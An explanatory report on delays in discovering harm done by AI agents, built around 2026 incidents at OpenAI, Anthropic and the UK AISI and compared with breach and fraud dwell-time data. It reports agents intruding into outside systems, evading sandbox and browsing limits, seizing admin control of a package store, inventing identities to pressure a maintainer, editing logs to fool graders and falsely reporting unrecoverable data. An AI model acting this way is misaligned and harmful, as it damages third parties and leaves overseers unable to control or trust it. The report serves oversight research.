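# Delayed discovery of harm by AI agents and its consequences for oversight

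## What is meant by delayed discovery

When an AI agent does harm, discovery is delayed if the people responsible recognise the harm only weeks or months after the agent has finished. The affected party may hear of it later still. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Companies and individuals use agents to write and run code, search the web, and work in databases and online accounts. An agent sometimes does harm on a real system, for example by deleting files that someone needed or getting into a part of a website that the owner keeps closed.

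How long harm goes undiscovered matters for oversight because people who give an agent wide freedom usually count on noticing its mistakes in time to correct them.

### How agents work and what records they leave

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and writes a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page or run a command. Conventional software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The loop runs until the model gives an answer or something stops it. A task can take hundreds of steps, and no person has to approve each one.

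In this report, deployment begins when a customer or the developer's own staff put an agent to work where its actions can reach real systems. This is broader than the everyday sense of releasing a model as a product. The broader sense is necessary because several of the best documented incidents of 2026 involved agents that a developer was still training, testing or using internally. Those incidents are poor evidence of how often released products misbehave, but it makes little difference to the owner of a website whether the agent that broke into it was on sale.

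Each run can leave a transcript, the stored record of the agent's instructions, its actions and their results. The transcript also includes any chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Whoever runs the agent keeps the transcript, while the affected system keeps its own logs of the requests it received and the files that changed, so the evidence of a single event is often split between the two. A transcript can show the agent's task and every step it took, but the owner of the affected system cannot read it. The owner's logs may show strange requests without indicating that an AI agent sent them, or why. Both records last only for their retention period, the time an organisation keeps a record before deleting it.

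There are two ways to use these records. Live monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them, pause the agent or raise an alarm. Retrospective review searches stored transcripts or logs after the actions are complete.

### The stages of delay

Suppose an agent tidying a company's storage deletes a folder of backups. The deletion is the action, and the first harm may come weeks later, when the main copy fails and nobody can restore it. The first visible trace is a line in the storage log, recorded when the folder was deleted, that no one read. Detection comes when an administrator sees the line and recognises that the agent made a mistake. She understands the event once she knows why the agent did it and what else it deleted. Containment means removing the agent's access and restoring what she can. The company then notifies the customers whose data it lost and possibly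 discloses the event publicly.

The order can vary. A careful administrator would cut off the agent's access before understanding the whole event, and customers sometimes notice the damage before the company does.

The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment a responsible person recognises it. The notification delay is the time from detection until someone tells the affected party or a regulator. Security specialists have an older measure, dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder is present in a system before being detected. Dwell time fits agents imperfectly because an agent may do its damage in minutes and never return, while the detection delay keeps growing after it has gone.

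Monitoring mostly affects the early part of the sequence, up to detection. Without a log there is no trace to find, and the trace goes unnoticed unless a person or a program reads the log. After detection, the pace depends much more on people's decisions about how long to investigate, whom to tell and how much certainty to wait for. But detection can also depend on a decision, since a retrospective review happens only if somebody orders one, and containment can be automatic if a live monitor has the power to block.

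People can detect an incident well before they understand it. In July 2026, models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, intruded into Hugging Face, a US technology firm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first saw this primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. If the cause is a tendency in the models rather than a security fault, repairing the point of entry is not enough, and there is reason to review everything else the models have done.

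Public disclosure is the stage that depends most on the developer's choice. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also published six reports on what it had observed over the previous six months.

### The Medicare portal case

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, maintains a public website of spending figures and other totals, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of that service.

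According to a company statement quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent was an experimental, internal-only model that OpenAI was running during training and evaluation without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI gives such models research questions that published statistics are supposed to answer. This question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

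The dates come largely from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, lists the dates in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The table adds the prime minister's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event | Days since entry |
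|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | Action and first trace | The agent enters the portal, reads files and writes one | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | Detection | OpenAI's security team has documented the entry | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | Notice sent | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Notice read | Security staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
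| 14 September | Containment under way | Staff begin validating the report and hardening the system | 87 |
| 15 September | Flaw confirmed | The agency establishes that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 24 September | Public disclosure | The prime minister announces the incident | 97 |

The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no private account or password. According to OpenAI's email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, the agent read portions of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. It also retrieved aggregate statistics (totals for groups of people). The email reported no evidence that the agent had read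 patient-level records, deleted data or established ongoing access. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese likewise said there was no evidence that any individual had been affected, while investigations continued.

OpenAI's accounts conflict on whether the agent accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that give entry to a system. The September email reported no evidence that it had, but the statement that Gibson reproduces, from the end of the month, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Perhaps OpenAI learned more in between, or perhaps the two texts use the word differently. Either way, the affected agency received one description in the first notice and the public received a more serious one about three weeks later, so the understanding of the event was still changing after both notice and disclosure.

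People can also disagree about whether there was any harm to detect. The same OpenAI review found activity on other Australian government sites. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey totals, and OpenAI said it was unclear how accessible that information should have been. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the material the agents did obtain appears to have been public already. A reader of those transcripts would need to know each owner's access rules before calling either case a breach. The Medicare entry was easier to judge because the agent ran commands on someone else's server.

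### Where the 97 days went

The 54 days to detection are an upper limit, because the tabled documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the entry by 12 August, and a reviewer may have spotted it earlier. The company found it through a retrospective review that began only after the Hugging Face incident in July. For the first weeks, the transcript was in storage and no one at OpenAI was looking for this kind of event. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, took this as the main lesson in comments to Coker (2026) for *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Sharma argued that if such a well-resourced laboratory cannot see its own agent probing an outside system in real time, other organisations should assume that they cannot either, unless they monitor their agents as they run. The argument is reasonable, though the case does not establish that a live monitor would have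 flagged this run.

The Australian side could also have noticed the breach, since the agent had sent commands to a government server and written a file there. But in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after a month, the breach might never have been discovered.

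For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew of the entry and was still investigating, so monitoring played no part in this delay. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and conceded that it should have told them much sooner. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, adds that OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and to follow up with regular updates. The company had already apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026).

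OpenAI's email notice arrived early on a Thursday morning and went unread for almost 36 hours, until the daily check of the inbox. Services Australia's public page for reporting weaknesses, *Report a cyber security system risk*, directs anyone reporting a cyber-attack to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency. It is uncertain whether OpenAI used the address behind that page, but an inbox for possible weaknesses is a slow place to report an intrusion that has already happened. Services Australia alerted the Signals Directorate after the weekend, on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI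 for details on 22 September.

The notice was sent, then read, then checked, and only then reached people with the authority to act across government. A later official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has separate sections on escalation and on information sharing between agencies.

The delay between entry and notice was 83 days when both dates are taken from the same time zone, though many published accounts put it at 84, among them Bot Mutiny and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The figure of 84 comes from counting between 18 June and 10 September, the two dates that Albanese gave, but the first is the American date of the entry and the second is the Australian date of the email. The agent got in early on 19 June in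 Canberra, when it was about midday on 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. When the email arrived, it was still 9 September in California. One day hardly matters in this case, but the same mistake would badly distort a delay measured in hours or a legal deadline of three days. A catalogue that keeps only one date loses more information. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page files the case under 18 June 2026, and that entry alone does not show that the agency went without notice for nearly three months.

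Of the 97 days, at most 54 passed before OpenAI recognised the event, another 29 before it told the agency, and another 14 before the government told the public. Faster detection alone would not have shortened the last 43 days, but prompt notice in August would have let Services Australia close the flaw about a month earlier. The flaw may have been the larger danger, because it let an outsider run commands on a government server without a password, and anyone else who found it could have used it until the agency began its repairs in mid-September.

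Responsibility for the harm depends in part on which of these periods is in question. OpenAI ran the agent and for 29 days knew what the agency did not. The Australian government is largely responsible for the period after 10 September, and has also sought advice on whether the entry broke the law. Delay can also limit what people can repair. An action has a reversal window, the time during which people can undo it or contain its effects. Staff can delete a test file and close a flaw months later, but they cannot take back data that has already left the server. Delay can also limit what developers and the owners of affected systems learn from an event. When they first see it eight weeks later, the transcript may be the only evidence, and the developer may already have trained further models in the same way.

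## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Like the Medicare entry, many of the other agent incidents that organisations disclosed in 2026 came to light when somebody looked back at past activity, often after another organisation had disclosed an incident.

The table lists the main cases, roughly from the longest delay to the shortest. Two developers appear in it, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Every case except the last comes from training, testing or internal work rather than the failure of a released product. The last concerns a coding agent sold by the company Replit. Where only a month or a latest possible date is known, the delay is a range or an upper limit.

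| Incident | Setting | Harmful action | Detection | Detection delay | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic agent breaks into outside systems | Cybersecurity test | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6–8 months | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer |
| Anthropic agents send visa forms to a live government site | Internal practice tasks | May and August 2026 | By 9 October | About 5 months at most | Anthropic, while examining its tests and internal use |
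| Three more break-ins by Anthropic agents | Cybersecurity tests | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | Anthropic, by searching transcripts |
| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police | Automated test | 18 July 2026 | Between 18 September and 7 October | 9–12 weeks | Anthropic, while examining its tests and internal use |
| Medicare portal entry | Training and evaluation | 19 June 2026 | 12 August at the latest | 54 days at most | OpenAI, by searching transcripts |
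| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 5 days at most; 9 days | Hugging Face, in its own systems; OpenAI, through a security alert and an exchange with Hugging Face |
| AISI's test agents target real people and projects | Cybersecurity test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 3 days at most | AISI's security team, through an alert about outgoing data |
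| Replit agent deletes a live database | Customer product | July 2025 | Soon afterwards | Short | The customer, who saw that the data was gone |

Hugging Face's discovery of an intruder had led to the discovery of at least five other incidents by the end of August. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records and found three incidents, then found a fourth while preparing material for outside review. OpenAI found the Medicare entry when it searched its past runs. Had Hugging Face missed the intrusion, the transcripts of those five incidents might have gone unread for much longer.

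### OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings that did not reach the right people

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for researchers and other companies. The events that led to the intrusion began two months earlier inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report give detailed dates for these events.

In May OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. On many of their tasks the agents had no permission to use the internet or to communicate with one another. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a file it needed in an internal store of software packages, which many agents could reach. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the same store. That day, other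 agents used access keys that users had left exposed online to create files on Hugging Face, through a web connection that OpenAI had provided for looking things up. OpenAI found no evidence that those files were connected to the July intrusion, but they are the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing to an outside platform.

Staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store and it went down. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that agents had taken administrator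 control of it. They rebuilt the store, closed the route the agents had used and withdrew the shared credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. An OpenAI team had seen the board in May and OpenAI responders had seen it in June, but what they knew did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it is writing clearer rules on who must be told and who can stop a run.

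The signals staff saw were ambiguous. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so an agent that scanned a network may have been doing its assigned task. The compromise of the package store could be mistaken for a fault in the store. Staff treated it as a fault and repaired it, and the agents found another way through.

In the final stage, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and connecting the two parts proved hard. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems. At first nothing linked this to Hugging Face. The following day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face replied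 that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI thus learned that its agents were behind the intrusion four days after it became public.

OpenAI recognised the intrusion into Hugging Face 9 days after it began, 55 days after the first writes to an outside platform on 26 May, and 69 days after the first unauthorised message. The longer delays matter more for oversight because in late May OpenAI could still have stopped the agents by changing its own systems. By the time they entered Hugging Face, damage to an outsider had begun.

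Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding work with programs that check agents' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it did not run these programs on the cybersecurity tests. It had also removed several safeguards that customers' agents have, to measure the models' full abilities. Removing them made sense for the measurement, but it left the company relying on security tools that look for suspicious network activity and do not check what an agent is trying to do.

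### Anthropic's tests: unread transcripts and victims who saw nothing

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first results of the search that began on 23 July. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

The tests, built by a partner company, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The agents were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the agent attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an agent published a malicious software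 package on a public registry. In the third, an agent scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into an unrelated company's application.

Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open. People who believe an environment is sealed have little reason to watch for agents leaving it, and Anthropic later listed live monitoring and closer reading of the logs among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. The logs contained evidence, since in all four runs against the namesake company the agent eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. The agent that had scanned 9,000 systems came to the same conclusion about its target and stopped attacking it, but the people responsible for that run learned of the break-in only through the July search.

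The runs were also long enough for a person to intervene. According to Anthropic, the runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone alerted an hour or two into a run would have had most of it left.

Anthropic wrote to all three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything. The agents had got in by basic means such as weak passwords, and an organisation with such weak security may well monitor its logs poorly too. Hugging Face discovered its intrusion quickly, but agents ran code on 41 of its servers over three days, a far larger disturbance than a single agent reading a database. Its quick discovery is therefore weak evidence that other victims would notice a smaller intrusion.

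The registry's automated security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic. A defence can work as intended and limit the harm while the developer remains unaware that its agent has misbehaved.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the other three, but took longer to find. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts that also came from machines with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

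The January case also shows that a first search can miss incidents. On 30 July Anthropic described three incidents in good faith, but its account did not include this one, which took the longest of the four to discover. The company found it only because it gathered its records again for another purpose. A wider search afterwards found no other case of similar severity.

### Actions that looked ordinary

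On 18 July, an Anthropic agent running the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The agent's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for reporting information about the case. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

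Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to send forms. A monitor that only compared the agent's actions with that list might well have passed the tip, since sending forms is very common on websites. To see the harm, a reviewer would have had to read the text and ask whether it was true.

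The police were also unaware of the incident until Anthropic told them, according to their statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept investigators from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the most likely way for a person to see it and wonder who had sent it.

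CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to the police to 7 October, 81 days after the false tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to find the tip. If so, detection accounted for most of the delay, and Anthropic told the police within 19 days of finding the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

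*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports a second case of this kind, in which Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after the practice websites they were supposed to use failed to load. Anthropic did not name the agency. Visa office staff probably assume that an incomplete application comes from a careless applicant. The repetition is worrying because the August applications might never have reached the department if someone at Anthropic had caught the May ones and repaired the practice sites, or told the agents to stop when a site failed.

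Both cases belong to a group that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Agents submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own browsing tool. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the break-ins. From what is known, that seems right for the tip and the forms. Their small effect also helps explain why they took so long to find, since nobody outside the developer has a reason to complain about an action that causes little visible damage.

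### The UK AI Security Institute: an alarm within three days

AISI's agents caused more alarming trouble than the Philadelphia agent, but AISI caught them far sooner. In late July, it was comparing seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. As usual in its cybersecurity tests, it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

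According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5, which AISI was testing in 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, then invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

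On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network used to disguise where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious proposal. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The same model, Claude Mythos 5, published the malicious package in Anthropic's test, so comparing the two cases is useful, although the comparison is uncontrolled. In AISI's case, traffic leaving the test machines was being monitored, and an alert led directly to a review of the transcript. But AISI says this was general security monitoring, which detected the activity after the fact, and that it had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. The agent's use of an anonymity network triggered the alert, after its invented identities and malicious code had failed to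 do so. If the agent had used only ordinary web traffic, AISI might have learned of the incident from an outsider, or only from a later reading of its records.

At least one person publicly challenged the malicious code while the agent was still running, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. But the agent was using false names, so they had no obvious way to know that a British government institute was responsible. When targets notice an agent but cannot tell whose it is, this does little to help the developer find out sooner.

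AISI says its part in this came from accepting the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, then not reconsidering quickly enough as they improved. The mistake at OpenAI and Anthropic was to rely on barriers that turned out to have holes. In all three organisations, a belief about what the agents could do or reach determined how closely anyone watched them.

### When the agent's own account is wrong

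An agent can also delay discovery by misrepresenting what it has done. AISI's agent misled its human target in this way. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The deception was aimed at people outside the institute, and AISI could still reconstruct the events from the transcripts.

At OpenAI, some agents tried during training and testing to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice that they had cheated. OpenAI reports that the models wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, and that none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors read. It found little evidence of efforts to deceive human reviewers. This is reassuring about the July incident, but a review based on transcripts is least able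 to detect tampering that succeeded.

An agent can mislead a reader without altering any record. In the malicious package incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely took such statements at face value and described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September it withdrew that judgement, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun the model from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same statements also persuaded one of the monitors that Anthropic later tried on the transcript. The agent's account delayed Anthropic's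 understanding of the incident by about six weeks, but did not contribute to the original delay in discovering it.

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product, despite his instructions to make no changes. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin didn't need a monitor to discover the deletion, because the records he was working with had disappeared. But the agent's false statement could have led a customer to give up on data that was still recoverable.

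Misreporting explains little of the delay in these cases. In Claude's four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence. The transcripts mostly contained a usable record of what the agents had done, but nobody had read it.

### Why these cases are not a fair sample

An incident appears in the table only if someone noticed it and made it public. If the victim saw nothing, the developer had to have kept the transcript, searched it and recognised what it showed. Anthropic could find its three incidents in July partly because it generally stores the records of its benchmark tests. A developer that deletes such records after a few weeks, or never searches them, would have nothing to disclose. The number of incidents a company has published is therefore a poor guide to how safe its agents are, since a company with none may have safer agents or may not have looked for incidents.

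The known incidents also depend on where developers looked. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further search, through recent internal tests of unreleased models, which found more faults in the test environments but none that had led to a compromise elsewhere. The false tip and the visa forms came to light in October, in an account that also covered internal use. Tests are probably riskier than ordinary use in one respect, because developers often run them without the usual safeguards, but developers have also searched them hardest. OpenAI likewise reported on its own models in the six reports it published in September, under a scheme it had designed.

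Cases reported by customers have a different selection bias. A customer notices a deleted database quickly and has every reason to complain, but nothing alerts the customer when an agent sends a wrong figure to a supplier or opens a file it should not have read. Published customer cases will therefore tend to show short delays in discovery, so they are not good evidence that customers usually catch their agents' errors quickly.

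When a single search uncovers several old incidents, they all receive the same detection date, so each delay is the time between the incident and the search. Anthropic's earliest April incident has a delay of three to four months because the company searched in late July. If it had run the same search in May, the delay would have been a few weeks, even though the agent, the victim and the difficulty of the task would have been the same.

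The list is also too recent to include the slowest discoveries. If an agent did something harmful in August 2026 and its developer took as long to discover it as Anthropic took to discover the January break-in, the case would not come to light until February 2027 at the earliest. The list probably also omits errors that staff catch within minutes, because few organisations would publish them. The table shows that delays of several months happen, even at well-resourced developers, but it cannot be used to estimate the typical delay or the share of harmful actions that are ever found.

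## Detection delays in security breaches and fraud

The known AI agent incidents can't establish a typical discovery delay, but security firms and fraud examiners have measured such delays for much longer and across many more cases. Their headline figures range from two weeks to a year. Much of that range comes from differences in what they count and whose cases they see, so comparing agents with intruders or dishonest employees requires care.

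### Intruders in computer systems

Mandiant, a security firm within Google Cloud that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, has published statistics on its cases since 2010. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and its figures are based on targeted attacks. The median dwell time, meaning the time from intrusion to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. About 42% of the intrusions were detected within a week, but 38% went undetected for more than a month and nearly 12% for more than six months.

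The delay depended heavily on how victims learned of the intrusion. They discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. Outsiders such as the police or security companies notified the victims in 34% of cases, after a median of 25 days. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, after a median of 7 days.

The intrusions that victims discover themselves differ from those that outsiders report, so the 16-day difference between the two groups does not show how much time better monitoring would save. Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the victim has already missed, which are probably harder to detect. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, the order reverses, with a median of 12 days when victims made the discovery and 8 when outsiders did.

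Espionage and North Korean IT worker schemes took far longer to detect than other cases, each with a median dwell time of 122 days. In these schemes, North Koreans use false or stolen identities to get hired as IT workers and earn money for their government. Several went unnoticed for more than a year. They log in with accounts issued by their employers, so there may be no break-in to detect.

IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, measure a longer span that includes the time taken to contain a breach. Their 2026 study covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), and is based on interviews with the breached organisations. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the mean time as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or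 247 in all. The previous year's total was 241 days, which CyberScoop reported as a nine-year low. Only the 183 days are comparable with Mandiant's dwell time, because the other 64 come after detection.

Breaches that organisations contained in under 200 days cost them $4.32 million on average, compared with $5.65 million for those that took longer. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. These averages are not enough to establish that, because a breach that reaches many systems is likely to take longer to contain and cost more to repair.

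### Employees who steal

The closest human parallel to an agent may be the insider, who already has a valid account and permission to use it. The largest source on theft and corruption by insiders is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. The association asked its examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It included a case only if the perpetrator worked for the victim, the investigation was complete, and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. That left 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories.

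The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The figure was 18 months in the 2016 edition and has stayed at 12 in the last three. Losses were larger in the frauds that lasted longer:

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
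| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Part of this pattern arises because losses accumulate over time. Someone who pads an invoice every month takes more in five years than in one, and an agent that repeats a faulty task every night could cause losses in the same way. But an agent that deletes a database does most of its damage on the first day, so the table is a poor guide to how much harm a delay adds in that case.

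Frauds also lasted longer when the perpetrator was more senior, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. People with more authority can approve their own transactions and override the checks on them, and colleagues may hesitate to question them. Duration also varied with how the fraud was discovered. The median was 6 months when surveillance or monitoring exposed the fraud and 7 when automated checks on transactions did, but 24 when the police informed the victim. As with Mandiant's outsiders, the police probably see a disproportionate number of the frauds that every internal check has missed.

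### Why the figures disagree

Mandiant's figure of 14 days and IBM's of 183 describe roughly the same stage of a breach. One reason IBM's is 13 times as long is that it is a mean, while Mandiant's is a median. A few intrusions lasting several years can raise a mean considerably, but the length of the longest cases does not affect a median.

Mandiant reports the share of cases in each band of dwell time, which allows a rough estimate of the mean. If every case fell in the middle of its band, the mean would be about 115 days, and the 6% of cases that lasted more than a year would account for over half of that. Even if every case fell at the short end of its band, the mean would be about 45 days. The same investigations can therefore be accurately summarised by a median of two weeks or a mean of several months. The median is more useful to an organisation that wants to know what to expect from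 the next intrusion, while the mean is more useful to one that is worried about total exposure.

An estimate of 115 days is still well short of 183, so the two studies must differ in other ways. IBM's figures come from interviews with organisations, and Mandiant's from its own investigations. The studies also cover different cases, which can have a large effect. Sophos' *Adversaries spend more than 250 hours undetected in target networks on average* (2021) gives a median of 11 days for 2020, compared with Mandiant's 24. Ransomware featured in 81% of the incidents that Sophos, another security company, responded to, and in 25% of Mandiant's. Both firms measured correctly, but their medians differ because a company that mostly handles ransomware will see short delays.

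Examiners reported only their largest fraud case, although 59% of them had investigated more than five in the previous two years. Since long frauds tend to be large, the reported median duration is probably longer than the median for all the frauds that examiners see.

All of these samples leave out the breaches and frauds that nobody has found. A spy who has been reading a company's email since 2022 does not appear in any statistics until someone discovers the breach. The true delays are therefore longer than the published ones, by an amount that cannot be determined from the data. Investigators also underestimate the dwell time when the victim has deleted its early logs, because they have to count from the oldest surviving trace.

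Because these figures omit hidden cases, they can mislead anyone who uses them as a target. A company's average dwell time can rise because better searches found an intruder who had been present for two years, while a company that stops searching will record no long delays. This also makes the rise from 11 to 14 days in 2025 hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it encountered, twice their share in 2024, but spying may have increased or investigators may have uncovered more of the spying already going on.

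### Ransomware and the long fall in dwell time

Mandiant's median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015 and is now 14, but this does not by itself prove that defenders have become ten times faster in a decade. The table gives selected years from the series.

| Year | Median, all cases | Found by the victim | External notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 days | 56 days | 320 days |
| 2018 | 78 days | 50.5 days | 184 days |
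| 2019 | 56 days | 30 days | 141 days |
| 2020 | 24 days | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2022 | 16 days | 13 days | 19 days |
| 2024 | 11 days | 10 days | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days | 9 days | 25 days |

Some of the fall came from the spread of ransomware rather than from greater vigilance. Spies try to stay hidden, but ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, usually within days, so as they became more common they added many short cases to the sample. The effect is clearest in 2020, when the median fell from 56 days to 24. Ransomware rose from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's investigations in the same year, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. SecurityWeek gives separate 2020 medians of 5 days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. The 45-day figure is much closer to the previous year's overall median than the 24-day figure is.

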